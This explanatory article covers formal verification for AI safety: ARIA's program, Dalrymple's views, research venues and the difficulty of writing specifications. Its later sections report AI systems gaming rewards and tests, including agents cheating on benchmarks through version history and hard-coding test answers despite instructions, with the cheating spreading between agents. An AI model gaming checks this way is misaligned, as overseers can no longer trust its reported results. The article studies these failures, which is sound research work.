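It never chose a winner. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, an interview ARIA published in November 2025, Dalrymple says the last four or five leading models had all been more capable than he expected. He now thought general models would soon acquire most of the abilities the winning team was supposed to develop. When he told colleagues he would probably select nobody, ARIA's chief technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple quickly agreed, and so did the chief executive.

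ARIA moved the £18 million to the tools. In the revised plan of May 2026, Ammann says the program also changed course because timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The program now aims to make society more resilient to AI-related dangers, starting with cyberattacks. In the November interview, Dalrymple's leading idea for a first demonstration was a formally verified firewall that could protect the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control.

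This plan has a precedent in HACMS, an earlier American defense program. Its engineers installed verified components, including the seL4 kernel, in real vehicles, one of them a crewed helicopter. The components withstood sustained attacks by expert testers. But proving systems correct took much more effort as they grew larger, and Ammann expects AI to reduce that effort.

The new tools are meant for large numbers of AI agents working in parallel. One group is developing a common mathematical language for systems that mix software, physics, chance and neural networks. Another is building a database that can require a proof before it accepts a new statement. A third is developing ways for people to inspect the specifications and assumptions, because the trustworthiness of the whole increasingly depends on them. ARIA also invites teams to build security software with machine-checked proofs in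 eight-week cycles, and a separate team attacks what they build.

Grid balancing is still among the planned applications, but ARIA has not yet demonstrated it. In The Cognitive Revolution interview, Dalrymple says most of the work so far has been theory and he expects useful modeling tools at the end of 2027, when the program is due to finish. So the program hasn't yet tested the claim critics doubt most, that people can write good enough models of physical systems. ARIA canceled the machine learning work because others were making it unnecessary, so the cancellation is little evidence about world models either way. Still, the first applications are in software, where the environment is easiest to describe and formal methods had already succeeded. Dickson had recommended the same kind of work.

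### Dalrymple's change of mind

In April 2026, Dalrymple handed the program to Ammann after almost three years. ARIA's *Term-limited by design* (2026) presents this as a normal transition, since its program directors usually serve three years. But by then Dalrymple had changed his mind about the danger the program was supposed to address.

Part of the change was political. In The Cognitive Revolution interview, he says his work from 2022 to 2025 assumed that governments would make every developer with enough computing power use AI safely. He no longer thinks this is feasible, and cites a reported Chinese effort to stop relying on foreign chipmaking equipment. He still thinks containing a superintelligent system is technically possible.

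The other part concerns the models themselves. Dalrymple explains it in *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism, and the most important actions*, a dialogue with an interviewer who uses the name Vals, published while Dalrymple still led the program. AlphaGo's victory over the Go champion Lee Sedol had convinced him that an AI system could become dangerously good at strategy without acquiring any wisdom. Language models now seem different to him, because they learn from a vast body of human writing before developers train them to pursue goals.

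He says that current models are probably "in the right basin", comparing them to a ball that will roll to the bottom of a bowl from anywhere inside it. Today's models have flaws, but he thinks that if they reflect on and improve themselves, their values will more likely than not move toward good ones. He agrees with more pessimistic researchers that the bowl is small, in the sense that specifying a starting point inside it takes an enormous amount of information. A developer who began with an untrained network and used only rewards would almost never find one. But he believes that human writing contains this information, and that a model picks up much of it before reward training begins. He puts the remaining risk at 5 to 8%, which he calls unacceptable.

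This changes his view of specifications. Dalrymple tells Vals that natural language is the most effective way for people to tell language models how to behave, better than writing reward functions or giving rewards directly. He favors AI feedback guided by a document like Claude's constitution. In his judgment, OpenAI's o3, whose training relied heavily on verifiable rewards, ended up further from good values than Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, whose training relied more on AI feedback. The 2024 paper had placed natural-language specifications interpreted by a black-box AI at level 2 of 7.

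He still sees a use for proof. He wants people to be able to trust that AI systems have "their heart in the right place" without trusting them to make no mistakes, and he says formal verification helps catch the errors and deceptions that remain. In The Cognitive Revolution interview, he adds a new use for it. He expects both well-behaved and rogue AI systems to exist, and thinks that if the well-behaved ones can prove things to each other, they can defend against the rogue ones.

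Vals doubts that Opus 4.5 is already in the basin, because many users report that it regularly lies or introduces mistakes. Vals also suggests that there may be hidden ways out of the basin, for example through situations unlike the model's training. Since much of the argument rests on impressions, Vals asks whether pausing AI development would be safer. About the lies and mistakes, Dalrymple replies that a model can be in the basin without having reached the bottom, and can understand goodness without acting on it reliably. He thinks a pause now would be exceptionally dangerous, because openly available models are already close to very dangerous capabilities and defenders will need well-behaved AI to protect against attacks.

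Dalrymple also expects convergence for a philosophical reason. He believes independent minds, including those in other possible worlds, would settle on similar principles because those principles let the largest number of them cooperate. A reader of the dialogue calls this theory "only a promissory note" and asks whether the cooperating minds' values would be compatible with human flourishing in the near term.

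Dalrymple's evidence is hard for anyone else to assess. He tells Vals that it includes "non-transferable, non-data evidence from direct investigation", meaning what he has learned from exploring the models himself. A model that had only learned what thoughtful people like to hear could make the same impression on him. The experiments on Claude and OpenAI's models also give reason for caution, because good behavior in one kind of test often failed to carry over to another.

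## Conferences, reviewers and the history of contact

Researchers from both communities wrote the Guaranteed Safe AI paper together, but they usually publish in different places, and their reviewers look for different things. Computer scientists publish mainly at conferences, where a committee reviews full papers and rejects most of them. Formal methods researchers submit to CAV (Computer Aided Verification), TACAS, which concentrates on tools, the Formal Methods symposium (FM), and POPL (Principles of Programming Languages). Machine learning researchers submit to NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. Much alignment research appears instead on laboratory websites, as preprints or on internet forums.

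### What reviewers reward

Formal methods and machine learning conferences are about equally selective, but the machine learning ones are much larger. CAV received 261 submissions in 2023 and accepted 67, or 26%. NeurIPS received 21,575 in 2025 and accepted 5,290, or 25%. NeurIPS needs many thousands of reviewers, so a verification paper sent there may go to reviewers who have never used a proof tool.

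Reviewers at CAV check whether a method is sound, whether the proofs are correct, and whether the tool solves problems that earlier tools could not. Reluplex, which appeared there in 2017, did well on all three. Reviewers at NeurIPS check whether a method beats strong alternatives on recognized tests and whether the experiments show why. They might have considered Reluplex's test on 45 small aircraft networks too narrow. InstructGPT appeared at NeurIPS in 2022 without any theorem about how the model would behave. Its main evidence was that labelers preferred its answers, so a CAV reviewer would have found little in it to verify.

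Research on verifying neural networks has since spread into machine learning conferences. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report by a US National Academies expert committee, traces the leading approach in the verification competition to a 2022 NeurIPS paper. Research that uses AI to help with proofs also appears more often in AI venues than in formal methods venues. Stock, Dunkelau and Mashkoor's *Application of AI to formal methods* (2024) collected 191 such publications from 2019 to 2023, with 94 in AI-focused venues and 40 in formal methods venues. A few venues were in both groups.

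Newcomb and Ochoa found the 46 studies in their review spread across 26 conferences and a number of journals, none of which supplied more than one article. The number of studies per year stayed roughly steady from 2020 to 2025, while machine learning grew very fast. But they searched four digital libraries whose publishers do not produce the NeurIPS, ICML or ICLR proceedings, and they excluded preprints. The steady count may therefore describe only the formal methods side.

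Publishing on a website or forum is much faster than waiting months for a conference decision, and it lets a laboratory report an experiment that failed. But no referee can require a missing comparison before publication, and readers review the work afterwards only if they choose to. When *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* appeared on a forum, Steve Omohundro answered it at length below the post, so anyone who reads the criticism can also read his reply. People who read a CAV paper normally never see the referees' objections. However, a forum author can ignore a good objection, and a post on an unfashionable subject may attract none.

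### Artifacts, competitions and leaderboards

Many formal methods conferences also check the software behind a paper through *artifact evaluation*, in which a separate committee downloads the tool and data and tries to reproduce the results. CAV and TACAS require this for papers that present a tool and make it optional for most others. Papers that pass receive badges showing, for instance, that the artifact works or that other researchers could build on it.

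NeurIPS relies more on disclosure. Authors fill in a checklist about their code, computing resources, statistical tests and limitations, and may answer "no" if they give a reason. Reviewers seldom run the code, partly because of the computing power required. A committee member can often run a verifier on a laptop but cannot repeat the training of a large language model. If a company keeps a model's parameters secret and later withdraws the model, outsiders can't even repeat the final measurements exactly.

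Both communities rank systems on shared problems, but they score wrong answers differently. In SV-COMP, a software verification competition that TACAS has hosted since 2012, a tool earns two points for correctly declaring a program safe and loses 32 for declaring an unsafe program safe. Recent editions of VNN-COMP, the competition for verifying neural networks, have awarded 10 points for a right answer and deducted 150 for a wrong one. Under either rule, guessing raises a tool's expected score only if the guess has more than about a 94% chance of being right, so an unsure tool usually does better to answer "unknown". On a typical machine learning leaderboard, a wrong answer scores the same as a blank one, so guessing raises the expected score.

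The organizers of VNN-COMP run every tool themselves under set time limits. They have no answer key for many problems, but they can catch some mistakes by comparing tools. If one tool reports a proof that a network meets a requirement and another returns an input that breaks it, the organizers can run the network on that input to check which is right. A false proof goes undetected if no other tool finds such an input. Machine learning leaderboards usually have an answer key, but developers often run their own models on the test, and the answers may have leaked into the training data.

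Neither kind of ranking reflects whether the problems matter. The National Academies committee wants benchmarks for safety-critical learning that divide a task into scenarios and rate the harm a failure could cause in each. Developers would have to keep risk, meaning harm multiplied by probability, below a limit across a range of scenario frequencies. Suppose a braking system fails in one in 100,000 clear-weather cases and one in 100 foggy ones. If 1% of the test cases are foggy, an ordinary leaderboard would report only the overall failure rate for that mix, about one in 9,000. On a coast where 30% of cases are foggy, the rate would be about one in 330.

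The communities also meet at VNN-COMP. Each team's tool must read networks and requirements in common file formats, which makes it easier to try one group's tool on another's problem. The organizers now hold the competition with the Symposium on AI Verification (SAIV), which grew out of a workshop series and first met as a symposium in 2024, alongside CAV. On the machine learning side, ICML hosted workshops on formal verification in 2022 and 2023, and ICLR hosted one called VerifAI in 2025. The ICLR workshop covered both proofs about models and language models that write proofs and programs, so "verification" had a wider meaning there than at SAIV.

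ICML also has a track for position papers, which argue for a direction instead of reporting a result. In 2025, *Position*, by Singh and Chawla, argued there that formal methods are the principled foundation of safe AI, and that proofs should guide training as well as check the finished model. This put the argument before machine learning reviewers, who are less used to asking for proofs than formal methods reviewers are.

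### Who has to read a proof?

Artifact reviewers run the submitted tool, and software checks a proof line by line, but often no person reads the whole proof. Computer scientists have argued since the 1970s about whether such a proof should convince anyone.

Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued at POPL in 1977, and more prominently in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), that mathematicians come to believe a theorem through other mathematicians, who read the proof, explain it to colleagues, look for mistakes and use the result in their own work. They described two groups of topologists who reached contradictory results about the same object. The groups exchanged proofs, and neither could find an error in the other's. The balance of opinion shifted only when a third group produced another proof.

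A proof that a program is correct is long and full of trivial steps. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis argued in their paper that nobody would explain one to a colleague over coffee or reuse it elsewhere. They concluded that without this social process of discussion and reuse, program proofs could not earn the confidence that mathematical ones do. They added that people's requirements start out informal, so someone has to translate them into a formal specification, and no formal proof can cover that translation. Edsger Dijkstra, a leading advocate of correctness proofs, called the paper "a political pamphlet from the middle ages".

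Proof checkers are a fairly good answer to the first argument. If a small, heavily used program accepts a proof, readers can examine that program instead of each proof. The social process then applies to the checker, which thousands of people may use and try to break. CompCert and seL4 also showed that engineers could prove useful properties of real software and that others would build on the results. The argument about translation is still strong, as the hole in the first formula for the email rule showed.

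The philosopher James Fetzer made a different objection in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988). He distinguished an abstract algorithm from a program running on a physical machine. A proof can establish something about the algorithm, but only observation can show how the machine behaves, because a chip may overheat or have a design fault. Ten computer scientists wrote a letter to the journal attacking the article and the editors who had accepted it. They had reason to complain that few verification researchers claimed to prove facts about physical machines. Still, the defects found outside seL4's proof are the kind Fetzer had in mind, and verification researchers now routinely publish the assumptions their proofs depend on.

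The sociologist Donald MacKenzie recounts these disputes in *Mechanizing Proof* (2001). One concerned VIPER, a microprocessor that British defense researchers designed for safety-critical uses. Its promoters advertised a mathematical proof of the design. Specialists had proved a good deal about VIPER, but their work did not connect the top-level specification all the way down to the circuit. In 1991 a company that had bought rights to the chip sued the Ministry of Defence, alleging that the claims about proof were misrepresentations. The company went out of business before a judge could decide how much a "proof" has to cover. MacKenzie found that even people who agreed on the value of proof disagreed about what one was. Some meant an argument that persuades a trained reader, and others meant a sequence of steps that a machine can check.

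The question has become more practical now that AI systems write proofs. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of compiled code from 123 open-source libraries. Few people will ever read those proofs, and a machine can check that the conclusions follow from the assumptions. But a community of readers still needs to read the theorems and assumptions to decide whether the conclusions are the ones they wanted.

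Experimental results need that community even more, because no proof checker can verify them. Anthropic and OpenAI got different results when they trained models on documents about well-behaved AIs, and readers could not have learned from either report alone how much the benefit depends on the training and the test.

### From interviews to joint programs

In 2013 and 2014, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that was among the first organizations to work on AI alignment, tried to learn what safety engineers already knew. Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran it, published long interviews with verification researchers. They included Gerwin Klein, who led the seL4 proof, André Platzer, who proves properties of cars, trains and aircraft, and Kathleen Fisher, who had started the HACMS program at DARPA, the American defense research agency. MIRI was particularly interested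 because it thought an advanced AI might rewrite its own software many times, and it wanted to know how such a system could verify that each new version would keep its goals.

The next contact influenced the field's vocabulary. After a conference in January 2015, an open letter collected more than 8,000 signatures. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, which accompanied the letter, divides the work of making AI robust into verification, validity, security and control. The first two come almost directly from Boehm's pair of questions, with "validity" in place of "validation".

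Russell and colleagues write a verification theorem for an AI agent in the form "if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the behavior satisfies requirements ψ". The agent can still do harm if φ is false in the real world or ψ is wrong. Their example of a wrong ψ, from Russell's textbook, is a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible. It can do this endlessly by emptying its dust container on the floor and cleaning up the same dirt again. The requirement should have been a clean floor. They conclude that nobody can verify the specification itself, because "beneficial" and "desirable" have no separate formal definition to compare it with.

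They also suggest avoiding the difficulty of modeling the world by verifying only that a system acts correctly given what it knows. An engineer might prove that a car brakes whenever it believes a pedestrian is ahead, without proving that the belief is right. Guaranteed Safe AI later proposed the harder approach of modeling the world itself. For systems that rewrite themselves, they point to an obstacle that MIRI was studying. By Gödel's incompleteness theorem, a consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. An AI that adopts only successors it can prove trustworthy therefore has trouble accepting one that reasons with the same logic as itself.

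*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* (ARCHES), a 2020 report by Andrew Critch and David Krueger, lists formal verification for machine learning among 29 research directions. It groups verification with transparency, as a method that helps people understand an AI system, and places learning from human preferences under methods for instructing one. On this view, a proof serves more to show people what a system will do than to instruct it.

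Open Philanthropy, a foundation that has also paid for much alignment research, funded the 2025 National Academies report. The report's committee had to identify gaps between machine learning and safety engineering in "culture and practices" as well as in technology. Its chair was George Pappas, who works on control and verification, and its members included the machine learning researcher Thomas Dietterich. The committee concluded that using machine learning safely in physical systems requires a new engineering discipline, in which machine learning researchers think about whole systems and safety engineers accept what is distinctive about learning.

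The National Academies committee writes that "ML components are specified by their training data", which is close to how a deep learning researcher would put it. It then concludes, as a safety engineer would, that developers should write down requirements for collecting the data instead of taking whatever data set exists. The committee describes verification methods as "orders of magnitude behind" the best perception models, and says it is not feasible to scale existing methods up to foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots. It also criticizes machine learning researchers for measuring the accuracy of single models while largely neglecting how whole systems recover from unexpected conditions.

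*Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a workshop for researchers funded by the US National Science Foundation, gives each community a separate job. Specialists in how people use AI would work out which guarantees people need, theorists would design new learning algorithms, developers of foundation models would train systems with safety objectives, and formal methods researchers would build tools to verify that the systems meet the requirements. This plan puts verification last. Formal methods researchers would be useful at the start as well, because a verifier's counterexamples can reveal a bad requirement, as the aircraft networks showed.

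The borrowed words are still in use. Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) has separate sections on "Specification & Validation" and "Verification". It describes verification as assessing whether a system works as specified. A test can do that, so the word no longer implies a proof, or even the "formal constraints" in the 2015 definition.

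Recent contact has focused on the software around AI models. The research organization RAND surveyed formal methods experts for a study published in June 2026. According to Society Speaks' *Verified Machine Learning Infrastructure* (2026), a public discussion page about the study, the question was whether formal methods could meaningfully secure the infrastructure on which AI runs. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, ranks formal verification of security properties ninth in importance. It argues that proofs can remove whole classes of vulnerabilities even if they cover only part of a system, and that coding agents may make proofs affordable.

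ARIA's Safeguarded AI program pays for some of this work, including Keystone, a project described in *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026). Researchers at Imperial College London and EPFL in Switzerland are building verified software for running language models. Many customers' requests share the same chips, so a fault could let one customer see another's data or shut everyone out. The researchers use AI to write proofs quickly and a checker to accept or reject them. The plan does not depend on what the language model says to its users. At a workshop in August, Idaho National Laboratory's *Grounded Reasoning and Artificial Intelligence for National Security (GRAINS) Workshop Breakout Questions* (2026) likewise asked participants how formal methods could put guaranteed boundaries around AI systems that behave unpredictably.

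Some of the same people have been involved throughout. Fisher, whom MIRI interviewed about HACMS in 2014, later directed RAND's cybersecurity initiative, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *The Great Security Update*, and became chief executive of ARIA in February 2026. Advocates want many more such people. The forum post *Funding Formal Methods for the Cyberpocalypse* proposes a fellowship called "FM MATS", named after a program that trains newcomers to alignment research. Its fellows would learn formal methods quickly and then apply them to AI safety.

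### Do alignment researchers overlook formal methods?

In the forum post *Alignment Gaps*, Kristijonas Čyras, a researcher at Ericsson, compares alignment preprints with academic research on related subjects. He thinks the preprints often leave out relevant formal work, especially if it uses different terms. He calls this an informed guess after a quick search, says he knows formal argumentation better than machine learning, and gives no counts.

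Čyras's best example is *AI safety via debate*, a 2018 preprint in which two AI systems argue about a question and a human judge decides which one gave the more useful information. By then, researchers in formal argumentation had spent about two decades on dialogues of this kind and had defined which moves a participant may make, who may reply and when a claim counts as accepted. According to Čyras, the preprint doesn't mention these researchers, and later researchers used their methods to formalize debate.

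Čyras's case about interpretability is weaker. Interpretability researchers try to discover what computation a network has learned, while a verifier usually needs to be given a property to check. He points to formal methods that produce explanations, such as a rule that an income within a certain range and no missed payments are enough for a loan, whatever the other inputs. He adds that tools can verify some properties of networks with hundreds of millions of parameters in seconds, though his source is a private conversation. The largest network in VNN-COMP 2025 comes close to that size, so the claim is plausible for narrow properties, but explaining a language model's reasoning is a much larger task.

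One commenter compared the complaint to asking why a paper on human psychology doesn't cite research on mice. Čyras replied that he doesn't expect authors to cite everything related, but he wants them to search for similar work and then mention it, explain why it doesn't apply, or try it and report where it fails. This is a reasonable request, and a conference referee would require roughly the same.

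The broad research agendas don't fit his description well. Russell and colleagues cited seL4 and HACMS in 2015, Leike and colleagues included formal verification among their sources of evidence in 2018, and ARCHES treated it as a separate topic. Any neglect is more likely in papers on particular techniques, where authors need detailed knowledge of another field to see the connection. Formal methods researchers also leave out work. Newcomb and Ochoa excluded preprints, and Stock and colleagues excluded work that apparently had not been reviewed, so neither survey could have covered most of what the alignment laboratories publish.

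Stock and colleagues also show how hard it is to find related work by searching for keywords. Their search required terms from both AI and formal methods in the title, the abstract and the keywords. It returned 1,492 publications, many of them irrelevant because, for example, they used "specification" in its everyday engineering sense. Only 89 passed the first screening. The researchers then followed citations forward and backward through five rounds and ended up with 457 relevant publications, so the search had found at most a fifth of them. They had kept the search strict because broader ones returned thousands of results. They are specialists who knew what they were looking for, so an alignment researcher who spends an afternoon searching for "debate" or "verification" would probably miss more.

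## Can the intended behavior be written down in advance?

Verification can't start until someone has written a specification, so it depends on people being able to say beforehand what a system should do. Many machine learning researchers doubt that anyone can do this for a general assistant.

### Three possibilities

The 2021 forum post *High Impact Careers in Formal Verification* distinguishes three ways the search for a specification of safe AI could turn out. If safety is *formally specifiable*, researchers will eventually write down what it requires in a form a computer can check. If it is *informally specifiable*, they will write it down in mathematics or philosophy but find no workable way to check it by computer. If it is *nonspecifiable*, they will never write it down at all. Formal verification is useful only in the first case. The author concedes that better tools might move a problem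 from the second case to the first, but says a tenfold increase in engineering effort is enough to stop a project.

The author estimates a two-thirds to three-quarters chance that experts in verification tools can't do much to prevent an AI catastrophe. This estimate depends partly on how the author expects things to go wrong. If one programming error could cause a disaster, a proof that rules out the error could prevent it. But if the harm builds up over years from many systems that each pursue slightly the wrong goal, implementing those goals more precisely won't help. The author therefore challenges believers in specification to describe a plausible disaster that depends on whether a program obeyed a particular specification.

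It also quotes Tony Hoare, who by 1995 had changed his mind about the need for proofs. He had expected programmers to welcome formal methods as their programs grew, but he found that failures nearly always came from inadequate analysis of requirements or inadequate management, which proofs don't fix.

Koen Holtman, an independent alignment researcher who had worked on formal methods in Eindhoven in the 1990s, came to the opposite conclusion in an online discussion the same year. He had chosen to work on AI safety partly because he thought its open problems were well suited to formal methods. He considers it pointless to specify all human goals at once, and he has little interest in proving properties of millions of lines of finished code. He would state one safety property at a time, such as that an agent does not resist being switched off, and then develop the design and its proof together.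 His proofs leave out the details of the learning algorithm, so they apply whichever algorithm a developer uses.

The researcher he was debating replied that useful properties of this kind are extremely hard to state, and compared specifying alignment to proving that P ≠ NP, a famous conjecture in computer science. If anything, the comparison understates the difficulty, because P ≠ NP was already stated exactly and lacked only a proof, while nobody had an exact statement of alignment.

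Holtman's examples partly support both sides. In 2015, MIRI researchers defined properties that an AI should have so that it lets people correct it, but reported that they had failed to design an agent with all of them. A 2016 paper proved that some learning systems have a related property. Researchers can evidently write down parts of what they want, but these parts are far from a specification of a safe assistant.

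### Meeting the email formula and missing its point

The email rule is much simpler than alignment, and it still took two attempts to write. The first formula required only that an approval come before the email. The second also required that nobody edit the file after the approval and before the email. The four runs below use a confidential price list.

| What happens | First formula | Second formula | Would the manager object? |
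|---|---|---|---|
| The manager approves the list, a colleague changes the prices, and the agent sends it | Met | Broken | Yes |
| The manager approves the list, its prices update from a linked spreadsheet, and the agent sends it | Met | Met | Yes |
| The manager approves the list for one client, and the agent sends it to a competitor | Met | Met | Yes |
| The manager approves the list, a colleague corrects a spelling mistake, and the agent sends it | Met | Broken | No |

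The second formula catches the unapproved prices in the first run but misses them in the second run, because nobody edited the file itself that time. Neither formula catches the problem in the third run, because neither refers to the recipient.

A developer can fix both problems by treating an update to linked data as an edit and recording which client each approval covers. The fourth run, in which the formula blocks a message that the manager would have been happy to send, is harder to fix. No simple record of events shows whether an edit matters, because correcting a misplaced decimal point looks much like correcting a spelling mistake.

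A proof that the mail gate enforces either formula would be correct in all four runs, which is why a weak specification can be dangerous. *High Impact Careers in Formal Verification* quotes researcher Greg Anderson's warning that a proof gives people a lot of confidence, so if the specification leaves out something bad, they may believe the system is safer than it is.

### Written objectives and the systems that exploited them

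A training program tries a very large number of behaviors and reinforces whichever ones score well, so it tends to find holes in the scoring rule that the designers missed. The best-known case comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), which describes an agent that learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The game awards points for hitting targets along the course, and the researchers assumed that a high score would mean finishing the race. The agent instead found a lagoon where it could circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and never finished, but the agent scored on average 20% more than human players.

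*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) reports that researchers had collected about 60 cases like this. In one, a robot arm was supposed to stack a red block on a blue one. It was rewarded for the height of the red block's bottom face, so it turned the block upside down instead. A better specification would also have required the red block to be upright and lined up with the blue one, conditions that are obvious once someone has seen the failure.

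Krakovna and colleagues add that the problem can get worse as algorithms improve, because a weak algorithm may never discover the exploit and so may behave more as its designers intended. They also note that people sometimes want an unexpected solution, as when AlphaGo played a pivotal move that surprised Go experts. Without a correct specification, there is no objective way to distinguish such a solution from an exploit.

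These early agents had no information about what their designers intended. Current language models can usually explain the purpose of a task, yet reward hacking has continued. The evaluation group METR reported in 2025 that OpenAI's o3 reward hacked in 30.4% of runs on one set of tasks and 0.7% on another. One possible reason for the difference is that the model could see the scoring code in the first set.

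In *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) examined how AI agents had succeeded in 3,810 attempts. The largest changes were on SWEBench Pro, a test of software engineering. Its graders check whether the agent's code works, and the most common way to cheat was to find the reference solution in the project's version history. The researchers counted an attempt as cheating only if they had evidence that the agent had knowingly used a shortcut that affected its grade. The table gives the share of passed tasks with at least one confirmed case of cheating.

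| Model | Tasks compared | Tasks with confirmed cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 49 | 24% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 49 | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36 | 11% |
| GPT-5.1 | 104 | 2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 104 | 68% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96 | 0% |

The rise fits the prediction that stronger systems exploit weak specifications more, but the later fall does not. Part of the fall comes from excluding failed tasks, because a model that stops cheating on a task may fail it. This explains only a little of the difference, because Fable 5 cheated on 67% of the 36 tasks that Fable 5.1 also passed. The models also ran with different software and network access, so the figures don't measure any model's general tendency to cheat. For the same reason, *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, warns against combining rates from different tests.

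Luo and colleagues also tried to repair three flawed tasks. Blocking the route an agent had used could leave the same solution reachable by another route, just as fixing the email formula to cover edits still misses linked spreadsheets. After the final repairs, no agent they tested reached the hidden solutions, and every pass they recorded was legitimate. So people can close such holes, at least on narrow tasks, if they keep testing after each repair.

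### When the rule is already in the instructions

In those tests the designers had often failed to anticipate a shortcut. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied what happens when the instructions forbid the shortcut. The 17 experiments, with 20,111 agents, used programming problems in which one test required a wrong answer. A correct program would fail that test, so an agent could pass only by cheating, for example by writing code that recognizes the test's input and returns the wrong answer. The instructions told agents not to do this, and to write "ABORT" with an explanation if they could not complete the task.

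Most of the experiments used the model gpt-5.6-luna. Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams that shared a record of their work, 33% cheated in the first round, while the record was still empty. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence in the team instructions, which told agents that the system accepts code if it passes the visible tests. When single agents received that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty record and did not receive the sentence.

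When the record showed that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated too. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who then saw them still cheated. The habit could also carry over to a new problem with an empty record, where 70% of agents who had seen an accepted cheat earlier in the same conversation cheated, compared with 32% of the others. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

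Claude Opus 5.5, by contrast, never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with a faulty test, so the rates may not apply to other work.

These agents had two conflicting specifications, a rule in plain English and a test suite. Most of the gpt-5.6-luna agents followed the rule until something suggested that only the tests counted. Writing down the intended behavior was therefore not enough, although Opus 5.5's results show that a model can follow such a rule reliably in this setting.

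A verification researcher might answer that the rule should have been a program instead of a sentence. Vaid's measurements show how hard that is, even for a rule like "do not special-case test inputs". To count the cheats, Vaid wrote a program to detect them, and language models then read every submission it flagged. In the first experiment, 22% of the flagged submissions turned out not to be cheats. After a revision to the program, the figure was below 1% in the next six experiments.

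### How much do formal specifications cover?

Most proofs about image classifiers use local robustness, which specifies that all images in a small neighborhood around a labeled image should get the same label. In *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, Geng, Le and colleagues (2022) found that these specifications can fail to cover new images. In MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, the neighborhoods around the training images contained none of the test images.

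A proof about one handwritten 7 covers faint changes in shade but almost never another person's 7, because of how verifiers measure the distance between images. On a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, the distance is the largest difference at any single pixel. The largest neighborhood in the 2021 verification competition had a radius of 0.05, so no pixel could change by more than 5% of the scale. But if someone writes the same digit slightly further to the left, some pixels change from black to white, and the distance is close to 1.

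Geng and colleagues conclude that writing a proper specification for the images themselves is no easier than programming a solution to the recognition problem by hand, and researchers who could do that would not need a neural network.

Their alternative describes the network's internal state instead of the image. For the digit 1, they listed the units that were active for at least 99% of the training images of a 1, and those that were inactive for at least 99%. They then proved that the network answers "1" for every possible input that produces this pattern of active and inactive units. Of the 1,135 test images of a 1, 959 (84%) produced the pattern.

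This greatly improves coverage, but the specification now comes from the network it is supposed to be used to check. If the network learned something wrong about the digit, the pattern could contain the same mistake. Geng and colleagues show a test image that matches their pattern for 1 but has the label 7, and a person still has to decide which is right.

Formal specifications of ordinary software work much better, though they have gaps too. For *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) spent more than eight months looking for bugs in three systems with machine-checked proofs and found 16. The systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, each keep copies of data consistent across several computers.

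| Where the bug was | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unverified code connecting the proved program to the operating system and network | 11 | A server assumed that each network read returns a whole request, and crashed when it got part of one |
| Verification tools | 3 | A fault could make the tools accept an incorrect program |
| Specifications | 2 | A check in a client program was true by construction, so it could never fail |
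| The proved protocols | 0 | – |

The last row is impressive because these protocols are notoriously hard to implement, and the researchers found many protocol bugs in comparable systems without proofs. Most of the 11 bugs in the connecting code came from wrong assumptions about the environment, for example that the network never loses or duplicates a message.

The second specification bug was a subtler omission. If a client resends a request that seemed to get lost, IronFleet carries it out only once, but its specification didn't require this. Fonseca and colleagues switched off the protection by changing seven lines, and the verifier still accepted the program. The developers replied that they had known about the omission, and that they had proved *linearizability*, which did not include this protection as they understood the term. Fonseca and colleagues understood it differently. Managers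 and developers can certainly disagree about "approved" if experts can disagree about a technical term with a long history.

The seven-line change also suggests a way to find missing requirements. In what the researchers call negative testing, a developer deliberately breaks the program and checks whether verification fails. In the mail gate, the developer could delete the line that cancels an approval after an edit. The gate would still satisfy the first email formula, showing that the formula doesn't cover edits. This method finds only requirements that the program already implements, so it would not have revealed the problem with linked spreadsheets.

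### A task that no reward can express

In the cases so far, people wrote the wrong specification, but sometimes the language they write in can't express the right one. The standard rewards in reinforcement learning, called *Markov rewards*, depend only on the current situation and the action taken there, not on what came before. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) proved that some simple tasks can't be expressed by any Markov reward.

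In their smallest interesting example, an agent has two states and two actions, and must take a different action in each state. Suppose an agent makes a backup every morning and evening and can send each copy to a northern or a southern site. The two copies must go to different sites in case one site burns down. The reward may depend on the time of day and the site, but not on where the morning copy went.

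- "Morning north, evening south" has to earn more than "north, north". The morning reward is the same in both, so south must earn more than north in the evening.
- "Morning south, evening north" has to earn more than "south, south". The morning reward is again the same in both, so north must earn more than south in the evening.

Both can't be true, so no choice of numbers works.

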